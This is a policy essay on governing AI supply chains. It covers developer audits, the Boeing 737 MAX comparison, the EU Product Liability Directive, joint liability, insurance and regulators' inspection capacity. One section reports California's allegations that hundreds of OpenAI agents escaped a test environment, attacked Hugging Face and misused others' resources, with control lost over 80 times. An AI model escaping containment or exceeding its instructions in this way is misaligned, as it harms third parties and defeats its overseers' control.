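A voluntary agreement with the White House will soon extend outside inspection to more developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January.

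The companies will hire auditors before they know which standards the auditors should apply. An auditor can still describe what it finds, but without a common standard, one company's clean report may mean much less than another's. The agreement also covers only companies near the top of the supply chain, so none of these auditors has to examine a model after, for example, a small medical-software company fine-tunes it.

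### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let companies certify their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises large manufacturers to have their own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

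A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had relevant warnings years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, one pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not learn of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

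The airlines were in the same position as the hospital with its triage assistant. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning light for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The day before the first crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same fault and managed to land. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report in 2019, they recorded some symptoms in the maintenance log but omitted the most important ones, so the engineers and the next crew did not know what had happened. Users who don't know a component exists may report a fault honestly and still leave out what the manufacturer needs to know.

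Relying on a company's employees does not always fail, since flying became very safe during the decades in which the FAA delegated this work. It failed with the 737 MAX because the FAA lacked the knowledge and staff to check what it had delegated, and because the employees who knew of problems also worked for the company that wanted approval. Congress changed the law in 2020 to require the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it. The AI developers' new internal teams have the same conflict of interest and no equivalent of the FAA overseeing them. The cases also differ because the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country after the second crash, whereas nobody can take every copy of an open-weight model out of use.

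### When the company chooses its auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence on what changes when companies no longer choose their auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited polluted less.

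The researchers changed several things at once, so the repeated measurements may have contributed as much to the improvement as the choice of auditor. The White House agreement includes neither repeated measurements nor independent selection, and each company hires its own auditor. Both are also largely missing further down the supply chain. Makers of medical devices in the EU, for example, choose and pay the outside body that assesses them. A regulator could assign the auditor and guarantee it access for a fixed number of years, so that a developer could not replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. The regulator could also receive the full report, even if the public sees a redacted one.

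Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can test the same chimney with the same instrument, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter alongside access. Simple repeatable tests already exist for the triage assistant. An auditor could run the same few thousand past cases through every version and compare each version's suggestions with what the doctors eventually found.

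## Who pays when several companies contributed to a harm

Liability compensates the people a fault has injured, which inspection doesn't do even when it uncovers the fault. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to look for faults when no regulator is watching. Suppose the medical-software company could spend €20,000 on a test that would remove a 5% chance of a €1 million loss. If the company would have to pay for that loss, the test saves it €50,000 on average, so the test is worth buying even if no regulator knows it exists.

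The company would do better to skip the test if injured people rarely won in court. If only one in five could prove their case, the test would save the company €10,000 on average, which is less than the test costs.

Negligence claims against a chain of companies are hard to win because the claimant has to prove which company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The family of the patient who died of sepsis dealt only with the hospital. The hospital can blame the triage assistant, the software company can blame the March update to the general-purpose model, and the model's developer can blame the fine-tuning. Each of the three may be partly right, and each has records that the family lacks.

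### Proving which company caused the harm

Even good statistics may not show whether an update caused a particular patient's injury. In the earlier example, the assistant underrated 30 of a hospital's 300 yearly sepsis patients before the update and 36 after it. Suppose that every such mistake injures the patient and that the update corrected no earlier mistakes. The update then caused six of the 36 injuries, so each injured patient has a one-in-six chance of having been harmed by it. A court that requires a probability above 50% would reject all 36 claims about the update, and the upstream developer would pay nothing for the six injuries its update caused. Running each patient's notes through both versions of the assistant could identify the six, but the patients cannot do that themselves.

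Courts faced a similar problem with asbestos. A worker with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, might have inhaled fibres from a dozen manufacturers' products. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If several exposures were each enough to cause the disease, every manufacturer can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, so under this test none of them is liable.

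In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California held that a claimant need not show whose asbestos fibres started the cancer. The claimant must prove exposure to the defendant's product and a reasonable medical probability that this exposure was a substantial factor in the risk of disease. Britain's House of Lords took a similar approach to negligent employers in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Many former employers no longer existed, so victims stood to lose part of their compensation. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

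The same reasoning could apply if a transcription error and the March update would each have been enough to make the assistant underrate a patient. Neither supplier should avoid liability by blaming the other. But asbestos claimants could rely on a known hazard that all the products shared. AI components fail in different ways, so a court would still need evidence that each one was faulty in that patient's case.

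A proportional rule like the one in *Barker* would give the upstream developer the right incentive in the case of the 36 patients. The developer would pay a sixth of each claim, which adds up to the cost of the six injuries the update caused. But the rule would compensate patients badly. Thirty would receive money for injuries the update did not cause, and the other six would receive a sixth of what they had lost.

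### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

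The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now explicitly counts software as a product. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, include both installed and cloud software, and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. But information doesn't count as a product, so a developer that publishes only a file of model weights might argue that the directive doesn't cover the file.

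The table applies the directive to the triage assistant.

| Company | Liable if | Not liable if it proves that |
|---|---|---|
| Medical-software company, as manufacturer | The assistant is defective, even because of a component the company chose to include | The defect probably arose later and outside its control |
| Upstream developer, as component maker | Its model is defective and made the assistant defective | The assistant's design or the software company's instructions caused the defect |
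| A company that substantially modifies the assistant outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it | The modified assistant is defective | The defect is in a part it did not change |
| Importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | The assistant is defective and its manufacturer is outside the EU | The defect probably arose after the assistant went on the market |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | It did not supply the assistant |

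All of these companies can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. The March update would not excuse the software company if it had agreed to receive updates from the upstream developer, because the directive treats such updates as within the manufacturer's control. Arguing that the model behaved unexpectedly would not help either, because according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

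The hospital is not normally liable under the directive, although it may be under national negligence law. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the assistant for its own use. The software company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a nurse's mistake contributed.

The family must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the family has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, including documents they must compile for the purpose. If a company does not comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court would therefore presume a defect in a product that cannot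 keep the logs required by law.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the death. The family does not have to explain how the AI system works. A company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

A one-in-six chance would probably not count as "likely", so the comparison between the two versions of the assistant would still matter. The directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties in the case, and national law governs what others must hand over. A family that sues only the software company may therefore be unable to get the upstream developer's test results, which is a good reason to sue both.

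### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not solely for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial losses on their own, so a job applicant rejected by the retailer's biased hiring tool could not claim compensation under it.

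The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these claims by making fault easier to prove under national law, including against deployers and for any type of loss that national law compensates. It would not have created a new right to compensation. Courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, in some cases before the injured person had sued. If the claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty and that the system's output had caused the harm, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely.

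The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The job applicant can still use anti-discrimination law, which often moves the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant has shown signs of bias. Someone who loses only money because of faulty AI advice may have no similar rule to rely on.

### When one company cannot pay

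If several companies are liable for the same damage under the Product Liability Directive, their liability is joint and several. The injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them, and that company can then seek reimbursement from the others under national law.

Suppose a patient survives the sepsis with injuries valued at €1 million. A court finds the upstream developer 50% responsible, the medical-software company 30%, and the supplier of the assistant's transcription software 20%. The medical-software company is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the patient recovers the full €1 million from the other two companies. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would recover €700,000. The table shows who bears the missing €300,000, including two ways to divide it between the solvent companies.

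| | Separate shares | Joint and several, developer absorbs the missing share | Joint and several, solvent companies split the missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer pays | €500,000 | €800,000 | €714,286 |
| Medical-software company pays | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Transcription supplier pays | €200,000 | €200,000 | €285,714 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | €300,000 | €0 | €0 |

The division in the last column keeps the solvent companies' payments in the ratio of 50 to 20. National law determines which division applies. The patient could also have sued only the transcription supplier, which would have had to pay the whole €1 million first and then seek the developer's share from the developer.

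Under joint and several liability, a company with 20% of the responsibility might have to pay for everything. This can seem unfair, but the patient had no say in which companies worked together, whereas the companies could have checked one another's finances or insisted on insurance. The rule gives them a reason to do so. However, upstream developers might respond by refusing to supply small firms or by charging them more, which would favour the large companies that already dominate the market.

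Asbestos claims bankrupted about a hundred American companies, so insolvency is a realistic concern. Even so, many US states have restricted joint and several liability. In negligence cases, California generally keeps it for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but makes each defendant liable only for its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. If €600,000 of the patient's loss were economic, the patient would recover all of that and 70% of the remaining €400,000, or €880,000 in total.

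### How contracts move the cost

The directive forbids any contract that limits what an injured person can claim, but it lets companies negotiate who ultimately pays. Poland Insight's *EU Product Liability Rules Overhauled* predicts that the new rules will cause disputes over reimbursement and require very precise contracts between businesses.

Standard software terms often cap a supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Suppose a medical-software company pays a patient €1 million for a harm, and the developer of its AI model was half responsible. The company would ordinarily seek €500,000 from the developer. If it had paid €40,000 for the model in the previous year and a court enforced the cap, it would recover only €40,000 and bear the other €960,000. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, can go further and make the customer reimburse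 the developer for patients' claims against the developer.

Such terms give the developer little financial reason to fix its model, even though it may be the only company that can. The directive gives small suppliers some protection by letting a manufacturer waive by contract its right to reimbursement from a small company that made a defective software component. The directive does not similarly protect a small company that buys its model from a large developer, which is the more common arrangement in AI. Lawmakers could fill this gap by refusing to enforce caps that shift the cost of a developer's own defects onto small customers, much as Colorado limits the use of contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination.

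### Blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that others, including other companies, share the fault.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American federal court allowed a claim to proceed that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. If that claim succeeds, a rejected job applicant could hold the software company responsible as well as the employer.

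Blycha and colleagues argue that a company cannot escape liability by claiming that an agent's exact behaviour was unpredictable. Published incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so this general kind of harm is foreseeable. California makes a similar argument in its case against OpenAI.

### People of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

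According to the complaint, during training and experiments OpenAI left out or removed safeguards that it includes in its public models. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

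No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. These claims suit an accident during testing better than product liability does. The EU directive, for example, would not cover the attack, because it compensates people rather than companies and applies only to products that a business has put on the market or into use. A nuisance claim also lets the state ask for changes without first adding up each victim's loss.

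The state is asking the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, pay restitution, give up any profits from those practices, and each pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, the number of people OpenAI misled. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably improve safety more than the penalties would.

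Florida sued OpenAI in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is claiming negligence and strict liability, among other things, and is also suing Altman personally. Personal liability could influence an executive who would treat a company fine as a business expense.

### Harms that lawsuits cannot reach

A developer may replace an AI model several times before a court decides whether the original was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The following year, a California court was still organising the growing number of similar cases. Its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) declared them complex and approved their coordination, over the objection of Raine's father and another plaintiff.

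Some developers also have no money to pay damages. The EU directive exempts free, open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption may not cover a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers, because the directive can treat free supply as commercial. If a business builds exempt software into its product, the business is liable for the software's defects instead of the developer, so it has a reason to test the software first. But when a fraudster downloads a model without safeguards that someone posted anonymously, there may be no such business, and the victim may be unable to find the developer.

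Liability also loses its effect when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer with €10 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing €1 billion in damage, and a €1 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent an average loss of €10 million to society. But the developer can lose no more than its €10 million, so the safeguard saves it only €100,000 on average, which gives it no financial reason to spend €1 million. In the largest catastrophes, even the richest company could not pay for the damage, and many victims would not be alive to receive compensation.

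### What insurance could add

Compulsory insurance could partly solve this problem. If the developer had to insure against the full €1 billion, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge at least €10 million without the safeguard and far less with it. The developer would then buy the safeguard or leave the market. But if the law required only €50 million of cover, the policy would cost about €500,000, and the developer would still save money by going without the safeguard.

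Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to overcome this effect. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay part of each loss, inspect their precautions, or refuse to cover them. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and have sometimes encouraged them to comply superficially or hide information.

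Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer. Customers may stop buying a product that injures them, but they have less reason to punish a developer whose experiments endanger strangers. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident that harmed a third party, though it was far from catastrophic.

Trout recommends requiring a few major frontier AI developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover. Ideally, the developers would own it together, which would give each a financial interest in the others' safety. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

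Insurers would find it difficult to set premiums because they have no record of AI catastrophes to base them on. They would need the kind of access that outside evaluators have only begun to get, and a developer that can redact its evaluators' reports might try to withhold the same evidence from its insurer.

Trout also finds that insurance works best as a regulator when the law holds one party liable without requiring proof of fault. This conflicts with joint and several liability, under which every company in the chain might have to insure against the same loss. Lawmakers could make a frontier developer solely liable for catastrophes its models cause and require it to insure against them, since few of its customers could pay for the damage anyway. They could keep joint and several liability for injuries like the patient's, where the companies can afford the damages and the patient cannot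 tell which was at fault.

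## What it costs to monitor many parties

Most lawsuits begin after someone has been hurt. A regulator that wants to prevent the harm has to check companies beforehand, and its chance of catching any one violator depends heavily on how many companies it has to watch.

### Deterrence and the number of companies

Economists often analyse enforcement with a model that Gary Becker published in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about profit obeys a rule if pF > g, where p is its chance of being caught, F is the fine and g is what it would gain by breaking the rule.

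Suppose a regulator can carry out 100 inspections a year, a company gains €200,000 a year by skipping safeguards, and an inspection always reveals this. If the rule covers 20 frontier developers, the regulator can inspect each one five times a year and catch every offender, so any fine above €200,000 is enough to make skipping safeguards unprofitable. If the rule instead covers 18,000 downstream developers and the regulator picks 100 at random, each has a 0.56% chance of being inspected, so the fine would have to exceed €36 million to have the same effect.

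| Companies covered | Inspections per company per year | Fine needed to deter | Inspections needed if the fine is €15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | €200,000 | 1 |
| 7,500 | 0.0133 | €15 million | 100 |
| 18,000 | 0.0056 | €36 million | 240 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | €200 million | 1,334 |

The €15 million in the last column comes from the EU's AI Act. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A frontier developer with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

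Small companies that break the rules on AI systems can be fined at most the lower of the two amounts. For a software company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is €300,000, so complying would be cheaper than risking the fine only if the chance of being caught were at least two in three. With random checks, regulators would have to inspect 12,000 of 18,000 such companies each year. Raising the limit would not help much, because a company that size cannot pay a €36 million fine.

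Inspectors also miss things. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of finding the problem, the fine for the 18,000 rises to €72 million. Five such inspections of a frontier developer would still have about a 97% chance of finding the problem, if their results are independent.

A sensible regulator would use complaints and tips to decide which companies to inspect. Suppose 900 of the 18,000 companies are breaking the rule. Inspecting 100 companies a year at random would catch about five of them. If half the companies inspected because of complaints and tips were offenders, 100 inspections would catch 50. An offender's chance of being caught would rise to 5.6%, and the necessary fine would fall to €3.6 million. The AI Office has opened channels for such reports, including one for companies that want to report the provider of the model they build on, according to the European Commission's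 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But tips depend on somebody noticing the fault, and a hospital probably would not notice six extra mistakes a year.

Becker's model leaves out companies that obey because they think they should, and companies that break a rule without knowing it. An inspection can help the second group even if no fine follows. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied Californian workplaces that the state chose at random for inspection. Their injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were not inspected. This is good evidence that inspections improve the companies inspectors visit, but much weaker evidence about the other 99% of downstream developers, which would not be inspected in a given year.

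### How many companies and models there are

The figure of 18,000, from Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models in 2023, is out of date. Microsoft reported that Foundry, its current platform for building AI products, had 80,000 customers in October 2025, and it told investors that the number had reached 100,000 by July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). These counts are not directly comparable with the 2023 figure because Foundry is broader than the earlier service. Many Foundry customers may also use models without modifying them, which would make them deployers rather than downstream developers. But Foundry is only one of several such platforms. There is no reliable total, so a regulator would first have to identify the parties it regulates.

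Products are also becoming harder to trace to a single upstream developer. Microsoft offers more than 11,000 models through Foundry, and the number of customers that build with models from several suppliers grew fivefold in the first half of 2026.

There are far more hosted models. Williams and colleagues cited a figure of more than 900,000 on Hugging Face in early 2025, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now gives more than 3 million. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family alone had 151,448 derivatives, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research (2026) quotes. People were adding roughly 180 to 210 a day, so a regulator that inspected 100 models a year would cover about half a day's additions.

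Most models on Hugging Face have few users. About half have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). theCUBE Research (2026) finds that 1.5% of the site's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A regulator could therefore cover nearly all use by monitoring that 1.5%, but with 3 million repositories on the site, that is still 45,000. Download counts help identify where accidents are likely, because accidents become more common as more people use a faulty model. They are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, since an attacker needs to download a model only once.

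### Regulators' staff and budgets

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the units responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models had a total of 71 people in August 2026, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned numbers too low and recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

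Given these numbers, 100 thorough inspections a year look ambitious even for frontier developers. METR sent six people to Anthropic. If each inspection took six people a month, 100 inspections would take 50 person-years, which is most of what 71 people can do in a year. The same staff also have to write guidance and answer complaints.

National authorities will supervise most of the AI systems built by downstream developers, and several countries were late in naming theirs, as Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission says enforcement will depend partly on whether governments fund these authorities adequately.

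The money available per company also falls as the number of companies to monitor grows. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but has no power to regulate them, had about £66 million a year in 2025. That would be £3.3 million for each of 20 frontier developers, less than £3,700 for each of 18,000 downstream developers, or £660 each for 100,000.

BSI, a company that assesses products under the AI Act, charges €2,390 a day to examine a provider's quality management system (BSI, 2025), so a five-day check would cost about €12,000. With a €15 million fine, deterring 18,000 companies would take 240 checks a year and cost less than €3 million, which any large government could afford. With a €300,000 fine, it would take 12,000 checks and cost about €143 million. The low limit on small companies' fines is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of companies.

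### What compliance costs a company

The European Commission (2021) estimated in its impact assessment that an average high-risk system costs €170,000, and that meeting the proposed Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000. Assessing the system could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's price. Deployers would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

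These estimates assume that companies already do some of the work. CEPS, the research institute that led the cost study for the Commission, puts the figure at 17%, or about €29,000 for the average system, for a company that previously met none of the requirements (*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, 2021).

The Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied the 17% to all AI spending and concluded that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, which alone reduces the figure to about €3 billion. This lower figure depends on the high-risk share, which the Commission expected to be between 5% and 15%. The share may grow as general-purpose models spread, because a retailer can turn an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk hiring tool by writing a prompt.

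The largest cost is the quality management system, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. CEPS estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. The Commission left this cost out of its estimate because most companies making AI systems already had these procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

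Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, claimed that the cost would burden small firms much more than large ones. Voss (2022) calculated that a €400,000 quality management system would reduce profit by 40% at a business with a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €1 million. CEPS disputes the €400,000 figure, which appears to add a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost, but the figure is about right as a worst case for the first year. At the lower estimate, the business would lose 26% of its profit in the first year and about 7% to maintenance in each later year.

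Companies that already make regulated products have an advantage here. The medical-software company behind the triage assistant would need a quality management system under the EU's device rules anyway, so it mainly has to extend that system. A retailer that builds a hiring tool probably has no such system. It might have to spend several hundred thousand euros on procedures for a tool it wrote in an afternoon, so it would be wise to buy a hiring tool from a specialist instead.

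The AI Act already let the smallest companies use a simplified quality management system. The 2025 proposal to amend it extended this option to small and medium-sized firms, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

Regulating a supply chain also means rewriting contracts. In a 2025 staff document on data rules, the European Commission assumed that renegotiating a standard cloud contract takes a small supplier 30 hours of a lawyer's time and 30 hours of a technician's, which costs about €2,350. It put the cost of a custom-made contract at about €10,160. If contracts for AI components cost as much, a company with five suppliers would spend about €12,000 to €51,000 on the contracts alone.

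### Small companies and market concentration

Much of this spending is a fixed cost. A company with ten high-risk products can spread a €330,000 quality management system across them, at €33,000 each, while a company with one product bears the whole amount. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, offers the best evidence of how such costs affect companies, because it too applied to companies of almost every size.

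*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries according to how much they sold to Europeans. Profits fell by an average of 8% among companies exposed to the GDPR. They fell by almost twice as much among small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

The GDPR also changed which suppliers companies chose. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. The websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

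A hospital that has to answer for its suppliers might likewise choose the one with the largest legal department, even if a smaller rival makes a safer product. By the end of 2018, though, websites' use of suppliers and the concentration among those suppliers had returned to earlier levels overall. Concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most.

The effect on new products may matter more. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. They did not measure the benefits to privacy, and some of the missing apps may have depended on practices the law was meant to stop. An AI law would likewise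 be meant to keep out unsafe products, so a fall in the number of companies does not by itself show that the law went too far.

AI rules could have a smaller effect than the GDPR because their heaviest duties cover only some products, or a larger one because the model market is already concentrated and few customers can train their own models.

### Surveillance of users

Regulators can avoid inspecting every company by requiring companies to monitor their own customers, but this shifts part of the burden to users, who lose privacy. Some of this monitoring already exists. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that Purview, its compliance software, had audited more than 50 billion interactions with its Copilot assistant, up nearly 360% in a year. Such records can help a hospital trace a dangerous suggestion to a particular version of a model, but they can also show an employer what its staff have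 been asking about.

Monitoring is especially intrusive when offences are rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's million users want help with an attack. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 would-be attackers and 9,999 innocent people. Reviewers would then have to read the conversations of about 100 innocent users for each attacker. Banks' monitoring for money laundering is so wasteful for the same reason.

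People may also stop asking legitimate questions if they know someone might read them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after news of American internet surveillance broke in June 2013. The Boston Marathon bombing had drawn attention to terrorism two months earlier, so fear of surveillance may not explain the whole fall. But people ask chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and many would have more to lose from exposure than someone reading an encyclopedia.

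Regulators can monitor companies without monitoring their users as closely. An inspector can test whether a triage assistant is safe by running past cases through it with the names removed. Regulators need records of individual users mainly to find people who misuse a model, and a law could allow such records to be collected only for services with the most dangerous capabilities.

### Attention drawn away from the most dangerous companies

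A broad law can also leave the most important companies less closely watched. If a regulator made 100 inspections a year, chosen at random from 20 frontier developers and 18,000 downstream developers, it would inspect one of the frontier developers about once every nine years. A regulator would target its inspections instead, but every registration, question and complaint from the 18,000 would still take time from the same few experts.

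The history of the AI Act somewhat supports this concern. Its duties for the relatively few providers of general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule, while its duties for high-risk systems, which cover many more companies, were delayed. But missing technical standards also contributed to that delay.

However, individuals and small teams can be more dangerous than the largest companies. Those who post models without safeguards are often individuals, and a small team that greatly improves an open-weight model's skill in biology could create a risk that no frontier developer would accept. A regulator that watches only large companies will learn about such a team late, if at all.

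### Covering only the largest developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that preventive rules for the most serious risks should apply to large AI developers, whatever models they make. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect five to ten American companies to be at the frontier. With ten companies, the regulator in the earlier example could inspect each one ten times a year.

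They prefer this to a threshold based on training compute, which they think will increasingly miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data. If the threshold were based on dangerous behaviour instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for such behaviour.

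Rules that apply to a whole company can also cover dangers that don't come from a single model. A developer might lose an important research secret to a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous together if one can act independently and the other knows about biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies across all their models. The law then wouldn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, as the EU tries to do with its one-third rule.

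Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally critical of rules based on how AI is used. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, among other things. They argue that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They worry that such rules would move every decision about AI to senior managers and discourage the experiments that help organisations learn to use a new technology.

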